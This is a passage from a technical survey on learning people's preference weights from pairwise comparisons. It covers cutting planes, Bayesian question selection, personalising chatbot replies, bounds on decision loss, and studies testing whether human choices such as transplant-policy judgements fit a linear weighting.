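Zilberstein and colleagues did not use minimax regret for their transplant study because a small regret over today's policies may grow when the set of achievable policies changes. To compare it with other methods, they defined regret over every imaginary option of length 1. A maximum regret of ε²/2 then implies a weight error of at most ε, by the identity they used for sieving. Like the analytic-centre method, minimax regret gives no advance limit on the number of questions.

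### Keeping probabilities instead of a region

A single wrong answer can make a cutting method permanently discard the true weights. According to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), such methods are highly vulnerable to false answers unless they are designed to account for them.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose σ is 0.1 and a driver picks the motorway over the coast road. The chance of this choice is 69% under weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 27% under equal weights. Equal weights therefore become about 2.6 times less likely relative to the first set, but the learner does not discard them, and later answers can make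 them more likely again.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to learn how people want a car to drive. The method constructs pairs of trajectories that obey the car's dynamics and chooses the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the distribution before rescaling. In a driving simulation, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not construct new ones. The researchers also tested it with people.

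*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) states the rule as maximising the smaller of the two amounts that the answers could remove from the current distribution. Let p be the chance of the first answer, averaged over that distribution. The first answer removes 1 − p and the second removes p, so the best question has p = 1/2. The paper also generates questions in batches, which is quicker, but a question can't be chosen using the answers to others in its batch.

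Bayesian methods can also use regret when the goal is good behaviour rather than accurate weights. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith. The rule selects two sets of weights for which each set's best option is a poor choice under the other, and the person compares those two options.

### Choosing questions for chatbot users

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) applies the halving rule to chatbot replies but changes how answers update the distribution. Its method, AMPLe, multiplies the probability of all weights that agree with an answer by 1 − γ and the rest by γ, where γ is a fixed number below one half. With γ at 0.2, each answer that contradicts a set of weights makes that set four times less likely relative to those that agree. AMPLe then takes the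 most probable weights as its estimate.

For any γ above zero, these are the weights that contradict the fewest answers. The value of γ affects the estimate only through the choice of questions, which helps explain why changing it from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference in their tests with an exact user.

The change addresses a bias that can arise when the learner assumes the wrong amount of error. In the paper's example, a person with weights of (0.1, 0.9) always answers correctly, but the learner uses the logistic model with σ fixed at 1. Most pairs differ by (−1, 0), so the person would always reject the first option, whatever the weights. The logistic model nevertheless treats these consistent rejections as evidence of a large first weight. The person's answer to one other pair, which differs by (−4, 1), shows that the first weight is below 0.2. The estimate still goes to (1, 0) if there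 are at least 19 uninformative pairs for each informative one.

AMPLe determines that the first weight is below 0.2 but cannot narrow it further with these pairs. The paper reports its average error as zero, but a random choice from that range would have an average error of about 0.07. The example does not show that logistic updating fails in general, because the bias arises from a wrong σ that the learner cannot adjust.

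The experiments used simulated users and three scores per reply. In the conversation task, the scores measured harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the user's weights were (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). In the summary task, two scores measured general quality and one measured faithfulness, with weights of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). The learner chose from 1,000 pairs of replies. The table shows the percentage of preferences each method predicted wrongly after 20 answers. Erratic users gave wrong answers to roughly 10% of conversation pairs and 23% of summary pairs.

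| Questions | Update | Conversation, exact user | Summary, exact user | Conversation, erratic user | Summary, erratic user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Logistic | 6.1 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 13.2 |
| Chosen | Logistic | 4.8 | 25.6 | 5.3 | 25.7 |
| Random | Modified | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Chosen (AMPLe) | Modified | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

Choosing questions helped much more with the modified update than with the logistic one. With the logistic update, chosen questions at first gave worse predictions than random ones on summaries, probably because the method also used the biased distribution to choose them. By 100 answers, the chosen questions gave better predictions. After ten answers, AMPLe's personalised replies beat those of the other three methods 76% to 84% of the time. With four scores per summary, AMPLe found the weights within 20 answers when the user answered exactly, and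 within 40 when the user was mildly erratic.

Oh and colleagues chose weights close to many of the available cuts, to make the differences between the methods clearer. AMPLe also did better than the other methods on weights from across the whole triangle. But all the users were simulated, and the method assumes that a person's weights are the same in every conversation.

They also prove that the probability of a large error falls as answers accumulate, but do not say how fast. The proof requires γ to exceed the chance of a wrong answer on every available pair. An erratic user answers near ties wrongly almost half the time, so γ would have to be close to one half, and each answer would barely change the distribution.

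### Starting with cuts and finishing with sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues combine cutting planes with sieving. Cutting planes shrink the weight space quickly at first but can stall at high accuracy. Sieving sorts small samples of options and uses the resulting order to discard others. It has a proven limit on the expected number of questions but uses many of them early on.

Their hybrid starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions and stops early if the remaining weights are close enough together. If they are still too far apart after 30 questions, it switches to sieving, using the list of imaginary options described earlier. With six objectives and a target error of 0.05, the list contains millions of options. The one closest in direction to the analytic centre becomes the first favourite.

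For each other option x, a linear program finds the weights that favour x most while agreeing with every answer so far. If x cannot beat the favourite even under those weights, the learner discards it. Each round of sieving then repeats this test, with the sorted order as added evidence. The extra discards require no questions, so the hybrid's expected number of questions is at most sieving's limit plus 30.

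They tested the hybrid in simulation with six objectives. At each target accuracy, every method had to find the same 20 random weight vectors, with a limit of 250 questions.

| Method | Result with exact answers |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | Did not reach the target within 250 questions |
| Sieving | Over 100 questions at finer accuracies |
| Cutting planes | Up to about 50 questions |
| Minimax regret | More questions than the hybrid |
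| Bisection | Nearly the same number as the hybrid |
| Hybrid | Fewer than all the others except bisection |

The random method updated its weight space the same way as the cutting-plane method, so the difference between them comes from the choice of questions. The hybrid did no better than bisection when answers were exact.

The hybrid's advantage appeared when answers included random errors, where it had 30% less error than bisection. Cutting planes alone also lost less accuracy than bisection. This may be because bisection never returns to a weight it has finished with, whereas later cuts usually involve several weights at once. Even so, the hybrid's weight error could be about seven times the target of 0.05 under the largest random errors.

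The simulated errors were milder than the errors many people make, because they could never reverse a preference with a gap above 0.1. The comparison also left out Bayesian methods, which are designed to handle such reversals.

### Why the best question can be the hardest

In the driver's second cutting-plane question, the utilities of the two routes differed by only 0.005. Near ties like this are built into the method. The options x and y tie at the centre c, so

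w*·(x − y) = (w* − c)·(x − y),

which is at most the distance from c to w* multiplied by the distance between the options. With options 0.3 apart, a centre within 0.1 of the true weights can only produce questions with a gap of 0.03 or less. The better the learner's estimate, the harder its questions become.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that nobody can tell apart.

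They also prove that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under the volume rule. Everyone picks each option half the time, so p is one half, but the answer reveals nothing about the weights. The rule gives the same score to a question where half of the possible weights make one answer certain and the other half make the opposite answer certain. The rule works in practice partly because the computer's search often returns other questions.

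Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which is

H(p) − the average of H(p_w) over the possible weights,

where p_w is the chance of the first answer under weights w, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person can answer confidently. Suppose two questions both split the possible weights evenly. If the utility gap is always 3σ, the person is right 95% of the time and the answer provides 0.72 bits. If it is always a tenth of σ, the person is right 52.5% of the time and the answer provides only 0.0018 bits.

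A near tie can still be informative if the options differ a lot but their differences nearly cancel out. The motorway and the coast road differ by (0.5, −0.1, −0.7), and the gap for the driver is 0.08. Two routes with a tenth of those differences would divide the possible weights along the same plane, but with σ at 0.1 the answer would give only about 1/86 as much information about the weights. AMPLe's rule rates the two questions equally because it depends only on which side of the plane each set of weights is on.

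*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen by volume, in simulations and a study with a physical robot. Users reported that the information-gain questions were easier. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped the volume rule a lot, but information gain still converged faster.

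Designers who use cutting planes deal with near ties in other ways. Zilberstein and colleagues keep the options apart, offer a "too close to call" button, and move each cut back by 0.01 so that a small mistake does not exclude the true weights. Bertsimas and O'Hair's 2013 version of the polyhedral method allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong.

The specific scores shown also matter. Wei and colleagues point out that (5, 3, 4) against (4, 4, 4) is easier to judge than (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) against (6.3, 5.8, 6.1), although both pairs divide the possible weightings in the same way. But the second pair may look more like real products.

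Eventually it is better to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. The learner stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. If the penalty is 0.01 bits, for example, the learner would ask the question worth 0.72 bits but not the one worth 0.0018.

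## How accurate must the weights be for a good decision?

A rule that stops when the next answer would add too little information is still designed to estimate the weights accurately. Someone who only wants a good option can often stop sooner, because a large error in the weights may cause little or no decision loss.

### From weight error to decision loss

Let ŵ be the estimated weights, x̂ the option they recommend and x* the person's true best option. Because x̂ scores at least as high as x* under ŵ, the number ŵ·(x* − x̂) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the decision loss cannot make the result smaller, so

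w*·(x* − x̂) ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(x* − x̂) ≤ |w* − ŵ| × |x* − x̂|.

The decision loss is therefore at most the weight error times the largest distance between two options.

Suppose the options score (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and the weights are (w, 1 − w). The utilities are 10w, 6 and 10(1 − w), so (6, 6) is best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. The two options farthest apart are (10, 0) and (0, 10), at a distance of about 14.1.

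| True w | Estimated w | Weight error | Recommended option | Decision loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.13 | (6, 6) | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.06 | (6, 6) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.16 | (10, 0) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the estimate of w is off by 0.09 and the person loses nothing. In the second, the error is less than half as large, but the loss is 0.2 because 0.58 and 0.62 are on opposite sides of 0.6. In the third, the error is only slightly larger than in the first, but the loss is 1.

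The bound is loose in the second row partly because the two options are 7.2 apart, not 14.1. It is also loose because the recommended option scores 0.2 higher than the other under the estimated weights. The middle expression in the formula always equals the loss plus this lead, so here it is 0.4. The loss equals the middle expression only when the two options tie under the estimated weights.

Small errors are even less harmful on average. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by e. The error matters only if w is within e of 0.4 or 0.6, and then the loss is at most 10e. For errors up to 0.1, the average loss is 10e², or about 0.08 when e is 0.09, so making the error ten times smaller makes the average loss a hundred times smaller.

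### One cone for each option

An option x is best for all weights w that satisfy w·(x − y) ≥ 0 for every other option y. Multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change which option is best, so these weights form a cone, called the optimality cone of x. Neighbouring cones meet where two options tie. For the driver's three routes, the motorway's cone covers about 30% of the triangle of possible weights, the coast road's 45% and the back road's 25%.

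To choose well, the learner only needs to find out which cone contains the true weights, not where they are inside it. It can stop as soon as all the remaining weights lie in one cone. With the three options above, comparing (10, 0) with (6, 6) and then the winner with (0, 10) identifies the best one. If (6, 6) wins both times, the learner can choose it even though w could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

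Bisecting w is slower here because the cuts do not fall on the boundaries between cones. For someone with a w of 0.62, it takes six questions to narrow the range to a single cone, at 0.609 to 0.625. But after three questions the range is 0.5 to 0.625, and the loss from recommending (6, 6) is at most 0.25. If the person accepts that loss, the learner can stop there. Minimax regret uses the same worst-case loss to choose questions.

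A limit on the worst loss is also the more practical stopping rule when w is near a boundary. If w is 0.601, finding the right cone requires very precise answers, but the loss from choosing from the wrong cone is only 0.01.

When people err at random, the learner can replace the remaining weights with a confidence set, a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) stops when this region fits inside one cone. It receives a noisy numerical rating of one option at a time instead of comparisons. The number of ratings it needs depends on a measure much like Zhao and Jun's, but covering only the pairs that include the best option, so the order of the other options doesn't matter.

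Soare and colleagues tested this with between 2 and 10 objectives. For each objective, one option scored 1 on it and 0 on the rest, and an extra option was almost identical to the first. Only the first objective had any weight. To separate the top two options, the learner had to establish that the second weight was zero, and the best way was to collect ratings of the second option, even though that option was worthless. As the number of objectives grew, a method that concentrated on estimating this weight needed hardly any more ratings, while methods that estimated every weight equally well needed many more. The top two options had utilities of 2 and 1.9999, so anyone willing to accept a small loss could have stopped much earlier.

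*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives a method that stops once it can identify the best k options with an error probability of at most δ. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum.

### How few measurements settle a decision

A learner that could measure the exact value of w*·q for a vector q, such as the utility gap between two options, might need very few measurements. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, ask when a set of measurements chosen in advance will identify the best option, whatever the true weights are within a known region.

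An option is a contender if it is best for some weights in the region. If the region is convex and excludes its boundary, the measurements are sufficient exactly when every difference between two contenders is a linear combination of the measured vectors. The smallest sufficient number of measurements is therefore d*, the number of independent directions among those differences. It is never larger than the intrinsic dimension d, which is the same count taken over all options.

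The condition is sufficient because the learner can calculate the utility gap between any two contenders from the measured values. To see why it is necessary, suppose the measured values don't determine the gap between two contenders with neighbouring cones. From weights in the region at which these two tie, a small shift can favour either one without changing any measured value, so the same measurements are consistent with two different best options.

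One application is choosing whom to interview for a job. Suppose three applicants' CVs show that their values are between 8 and 9, between 6 and 8.5, and between 3 and 5, and an interview reveals the exact value. To hire one person, an employer has to interview the first two applicants but not the third. To hire two, the employer doesn't have to interview anyone, because the first two applicants are certain to be the best two.

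*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city planning a subway line, where studying the building costs of each segment can take months. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (Ye, Amin and Özdağlar, 2026) tests a similar routing problem, with segment costs as the unknown weights, on a grid with 40 segments and 70 possible routes. The routes vary in only 16 independent directions. The planner also knows that segments outside a certain corridor are far too expensive, which reduces d* to 7, so seven exact measurements are enough to find the cheapest route for any costs in the region.

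Ye and colleagues prove that computing d* is NP-hard, and that even checking whether the learner needs any measurements is intractable in general. They instead settle the decision for one person at a time. The learner picks some weights that fit the measurements so far and finds the best option under them. It then looks for other weights that also fit but make a different option better. If it finds any, it moves in a straight line from the first weights towards the others until it reaches a boundary where two options tie, and measures the utility gap between those options. Each measurement covers a new independent direction, so the learner needs at most d* of them. The computation is also fast under a standard regularity condition on the options.

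The learner can repeat this for n people and keep all the measured vectors as a fixed questionnaire. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the questionnaire fails to settle a new person's decision is at most

(4/n)(6d* + log(e/δ)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With d* at 7 and δ at 0.05, about 3,700 people are enough to keep this chance below 5%. The new person must come from the same population.

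These results do not carry over directly to comparisons, which reveal only the sign of a utility gap. If the learner knows that the driver values the motorway 0.08 above the coast road and the back road 0.04 below the coast road, it can calculate that the motorway leads the back road by 0.12. But if another driver says only that the motorway and the back road are both better than the coast road, the learner can't tell which of the two is better.

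A learner that can invent options could use bisection to estimate the ratios between the d* values, so the number of comparisons would grow with d* instead of k. Bennouna and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the measurements still lead to an optimal decision. However, how small they must be depends on how close the true weights are to a boundary, and the learner doesn't know that distance in advance. Ye and colleagues leave open how many noisy measurements are needed.

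### Learning from choices

A navigation program can also learn from the roads a driver takes, without asking any questions. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) study a learner that faces a new set of options in each round. It recommends one, then sees which option the person would have chosen, but never sees any utilities. A choice from ten routes is equivalent to nine comparisons, but the learner can't choose which ones. They measure the learner's success by regret, the total decision loss over all rounds.

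Besbes and colleagues' first result concerns a single new set of options. It assumes that the weights are scaled to length 1 and that no two options are more than 1 apart. If the angle θ between the estimated and true weights is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible loss is exactly sin θ. They prove this by constructing two options whose difference is at right angles to the estimated weights. The two options tie under those weights, so the learner may pick the worse one.

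For example, weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are at an angle of 13 degrees to the driver's true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the sine of that angle is 0.23. With the true weights again scaled to add up to 1, the largest loss is 0.140. The simple bound is 0.141, so it is almost exact for the worst pair of options, though loose for many others.

If a range of weights is still possible, the learner can use the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains them all as its estimate. If they all lie within 10 degrees of the axis, the loss is at most 0.17. For some ranges of weights, no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

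Using this axis in every round can fail badly, however, because it may lie on the edge of the remaining weights. The learner may then recommend the worse of two options that nearly tie under its estimate, and the person's choice rules out only a small part of the remaining weights. Besbes and colleagues construct a sequence of options in which the learner loses at least 0.17 in every round and learns almost nothing. They instead enclose the remaining weights in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and use that cone's axis, which lies well inside it. A mistake that causes a large loss then rules out a substantial part of the cone. The regret over T rounds is at most of order k⁴ log T.

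*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains how a method by Gollapudi and colleagues lowers this to k log T. Whenever a recommendation is at least 1/T worse for the person than their own choice, that choice removes a constant fraction of the volume of a slightly enlarged weight space. This volume can shrink by a factor of at most about T^k, so there are on the order of k log T such rounds. The losses in all other rounds add up to at most 1.

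*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that the regret can stay below a constant times √k for any number of rounds T, and that no method can improve on the √k rate. The constant is about two million, while a single round adds at most 2 to the regret, so this guarantee has no practical use on its own.

A second paper, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026), extends a faster method by Gupta and colleagues and has much smaller constants. For three objectives, weights of length at most 1 and options at most 1 apart, its basic theorem limits total regret to 40 if the person always chooses the best option. If the person sometimes chooses badly, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the utility lost through those mistakes.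 For non-negative weights that add up to 1, the part of the bound that does not depend on mistakes grows only as log k.

A learner with low regret may never find accurate weights, since nothing corrects an error that never changes a recommendation.

### When accurate weights are needed after all

An error in the weights that is harmless for one set of options can lead to a worse choice when the options change. In the first row of the table, the true w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.59. If a new option scoring (9, 2) appears, its estimated utility is 6.13, so the learner recommends it over (6, 6), which has utility 6. The new option's true utility is 5.5, so the person loses 0.5.

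A learner can correct such mistakes as they happen if it keeps observing choices, but not if it finishes its questions before anyone knows the future options, as in the transplant study. In that study's noisiest simulations, the error was about 20 degrees. By the sine rule, an error of that size could cause a loss of up to 0.34 when choosing between options one unit apart, with the true weights scaled to length 1.

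Accuracy also matters when an organisation publishes the weights, because readers will interpret them as exchange rates. A point on the first objective is worth one point on the second if w is 0.5, but 1.44 points if w is 0.59. Both sets of weights lead to the same choice among the three original options, but they describe different priorities.

Averaging weights across people can also turn a harmless error into a worse decision. Suppose one person has a w of 0.5, which the learner estimates as 0.59, and another has a w of 0.68, which it estimates correctly. If the learner chose for each person separately, both would still get their best option. The true average is 0.59, so (6, 6) is best for the pair, but the estimated average is 0.635, so the learner picks (10, 0). This lowers the value they receive by an average of 0.1 per person.

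Independent errors tend to cancel in a large group, but stopping early can push everyone's estimate in the same direction. Suppose everyone has a w of 0.58, and the learner stops once it has narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.6 and records the midpoint, 0.5. Every individual recommendation is correct, but the average estimate is 0.08 too low however many people take part.

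## Do people's choices fit a fixed linear weighting?

Estimating someone's weights makes sense only if that person has fixed weights. One way to test this is to learn the weights from one set of answers and check whether they predict another set, as Zilberstein and colleagues did in their heart-transplant study.

### Predicting new answers

Participants compared heart transplant policies on six outcomes: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the chance of a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance a heart travels. Learning one person's weights took an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). The 26 people who finished then answered ten random questions, and the table shows how often the learned weights matched their answers.

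| Margin allowed | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

A stated preference counts as a match if, under the learned weights, the chosen policy scores no more than the margin below the other one. With no margin, guessing would match half of them, so 80% is good evidence that the weights capture something real about people's preferences. But accuracy varied a lot between participants, and a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 73% to 87%.

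The 93.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because either answer counts as right when the two learned utilities differ by no more than the margin of 0.1. If the random policies were spread evenly over the imaginary options of length 1, this would happen in roughly half of the questions for weights like those in the study. Guessing at random would then score about 75%.

The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers left them out. People who don't think in fixed proportions may find the questions harder and be more likely to quit, so leaving them out could make the linear model look better than it is. The researchers also never repeated a question, so they couldn't tell whether a failed prediction came from a careless answer, an error in the estimated weights or a preference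 that isn't linear.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the answers better, since these models can in principle pick up exceptions and cut-offs that weights cannot express. The test covered the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice in writing. The researchers gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations, then had each model predict the ten new answers.

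| Method | Accuracy across the three language models |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear weights and prediction | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear prediction for gaps above 0.1, language model for the rest | 74.6% to 77.7% |
| Linear weights alone | 82.3% |

The linear weights did best, but 13 people gave only 130 answers, and the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. The learner also chose the earlier questions to find linear weights, not to check whether people's choices depart from them. The study did not fit a nonlinear utility to the same people's answers, which would be a stronger test.

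### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

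The larger of the two studies has usable data from 52 people. On three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time (the lowest possible figure is 50%). Only five people never changed an answer. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the figures for the harder pairs were between 90% and 95%.

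Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (on one pair, 13.7 seconds versus 9.1). On the hard pairs, people were less consistent when their fitted utilities for the two patients were close (the correlation between consistency and the utility gap was 0.43). The random-error model predicts this pattern, so someone can contradict themselves and still have fixed weights.

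To see whether people's weights change between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Models of simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error agreed on 89.3%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Most of the disagreement between sessions would therefore appear even in a perfectly consistent person. The remaining 6.6 percentage points could come from changing weights or from random errors.

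In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) conclude from the same data that many participants' utilities changed from session to session. The comparison with simulated people supports this conclusion only weakly, but does not rule it out.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurately any model can predict people's choices. On the hard kidney pairs, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right only 86% to 88% of the time. The 80% accuracy in the heart study may therefore be close to the best achievable, but nobody has measured how consistent people are on those questions.

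### Rules that no weights reproduce

Some people may follow a consistent rule that isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a driver rejects every route with a safety score below 0.5 and takes the fastest of the rest. If each route is written as (time score, safety score), this driver prefers (0.3, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4), so a weighted sum would have to give safety more than six times the weight of time. The driver also prefers (0.9, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.9), so it would have to give time more than three times the weight of safety. No weights fit both answers, and repeating the questions would not help.

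Psychologists and consumer researchers call such rules non-compensatory. In Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, a shopper picks an important feature, discards every product that lacks it, and repeats with the next feature. John Payne found in 1976 that people choosing between two apartments tended to weigh up their features, while people choosing among six or twelve quickly eliminated some based on a few features. Weights learned from pairs may therefore describe how someone compares two options but not how they would choose from a long list.

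However, some non-compensatory rules produce the same choices as a linear weighting. Suppose a driver always takes the safer route and uses time only to break ties. If scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.92 for safety and 0.08 for time produce the same choices, because one step of safety is worth 0.092 and the whole range of time is worth only 0.08. The simulated people in the kidney study followed a strict order of this kind. A good linear fit therefore doesn't prove that someone is willing to trade one objective for another.

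Moral judgements may be especially hard to express as sums. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that the weight of one moral consideration can depend on which others are present. They also cite a 2016 study by Cohen and Ahn, in which exponential functions often fitted people's answers to moral dilemmas best.

Keswani and colleagues then simulated fitting linear weights to people who break the usual assumptions. They compared random questions with two active methods, using up to 50 questions. One active method selects the pair closest to a tie, and the other is a Bayesian method that maximises information gain.

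- When the simulated people followed if-then rules, choosing the questions gave a marginal advantage at best, and with few features often none.
- When the weight of one feature depended on another, choosing questions still helped as long as there were few such interactions.
- When people switched to entirely new weights after 20 or 30 questions and there were ten features, both active methods did no better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 20 questions of the change.

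The Bayesian method still beat random questions when random error was added to the utility gap, but neither active method had much advantage when the weights themselves fluctuated from question to question. One likely reason is that a fluctuation v in the weights changes the utility gap between options x and y by v·(x − y), so the error grows with the difference between the options. The learner then can't get more reliable answers by showing options that are further apart.

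These simulations measure the cost of each kind of departure, but not how many people depart from the linear model in these ways.

### Priorities that concern more than one case

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that comparisons of single cases can entirely miss some of what people want. They assume that a person has several priorities for how a decision rule should behave across all cases. Some, such as saving as many people as possible, apply to each case separately, while others, such as equality, depend on what happens in the other cases.

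Suppose a rule has to give out two identical goods, one after the other, and each can go to either Ana or Ben. An egalitarian wants them to get one each. That preference alone doesn't settle who should get the first good, because Ana should get it if Ben gets the second, and Ben should get it if Ana gets the second. The two considerations cancel out, so the egalitarian's choice depends entirely on their other priorities. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority always cancels out in this way, comparisons of single cases give no information about its weight, which could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

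The resulting decisions can be very poor. Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring family a weight of 0.1, and Ana is a relative. All their answers favour Ana, so the learner puts all the weight on family and gives Ana both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.1, while splitting the goods equally is worth 0.95.

A priority whose effects only partly cancel can also mislead the learner. Suppose someone wants 55% of the goods to go to Ana and 45% to Ben, and measures the shortfall as the sum of squared differences from these shares. With two goods, giving the first to Ana rather than Ben improves the result by 0.6 if Ben gets the second, and worsens it by 0.4 if Ana does. The average favours Ana, and the same is true for the second good, so the learner gives her both, although one good each is much closer to what the person wants.

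The proof assumes the person gives equal consideration to every possible way of deciding the other cases. People may instead assume those cases are decided in a particular way. Someone who believes Ben usually loses out would choose Ben, which would reveal some concern for equality.

The heart study avoids part of the problem by asking about the results of whole policies. The scores include the transplant rates of disadvantaged groups, so respondents' concern for these groups can affect their answers. But a linear utility always increases with a group's rate, so it cannot represent someone who wants two groups to have equal rates.

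### Letting people say that they are undecided

Flanigan and Si's second argument is about questions that people find hard to answer. They distinguish indifference, where little is at stake, from conflict, where strong considerations point in opposite directions, by adding up the weighted advantages of each option separately. For the driver with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the motorway's time advantage over the coast road is worth 0.25, and the coast road's advantages in safety and scenery are worth 0.17, so the total at stake is 0.42 and the difference is 0.08.

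In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the total is below a threshold, and conflicted if the difference is less than a set fraction of the total. Suppose the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25. The driver is then conflicted about the motorway and the coast road, because 0.08 is less than a quarter of 0.42. The total for the coast road and the back road is only 0.22, so the driver is indifferent between them. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences, 0.08 and 0.04, and treats both questions as near ties. It is the special case of their model in which the threshold and the fraction are both zero and no priority depends on other cases.

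Some evidence suggests that people experience this kind of conflict. Keswani and other researchers published interviews in 2025 in which 20 people each talked through three kidney choices. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight people showed such signs in at least two of their three choices.

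Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway. The simulated people had five objectives and both thresholds at 0.25. When undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive objective, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the decision loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst choices.

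| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important objective | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The weights were noticeably wrong in all three cases, but most decisions were still good. The worst-case losses matter more where a single bad decision can do serious harm.

They propose letting people report indecision and learning from those reports. In simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, the absolute errors in the five weights totaled 0.014 after 100 questions. With forced answers, the total was 0.16, even though those answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the learner discarded undecided answers, the total was 0.34. Undecided answers narrow down the weights, as they do in the threshold model. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict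 and indifference, and the learner could estimate the thresholds along with the weights.

These gains depend on people reporting indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding. Participants in the heart study seldom used "too close to call", which suggests the opposite problem. If people rarely report indecision, the learner gains little.

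To learn priorities that concern many cases, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words. The learner would translate the descriptions into utility functions and use comparisons only to find their weights. Flanigan and Si have not tested this with people, and the translation could miss some priorities. The learner would still learn nothing from comparisons of single cases about a priority that always cancels out.

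### Making a curved preference linear

A learner can handle many nonlinear preferences by transforming the scores. For example, if each extra year of life matters less than the one before, the learner can use the logarithm of the years as the score. The utility is still a weighted sum, so the same methods work, but the learner has to know the right transformation in advance.

If the curve is unknown, the learner can approximate it with straight pieces. Suppose the time score has one breakpoint, at 0.5. Let a be the utility gained between scores of 0 and 0.5, and b the utility gained between 0.5 and 1. A route that scores 0.8 for time then gets a utility of

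a + 0.6b

from it, because 0.8 is 60% of the way along the second piece. The utility can bend at the breakpoint, but it is linear in a and b, which the learner treats as two separate weights.

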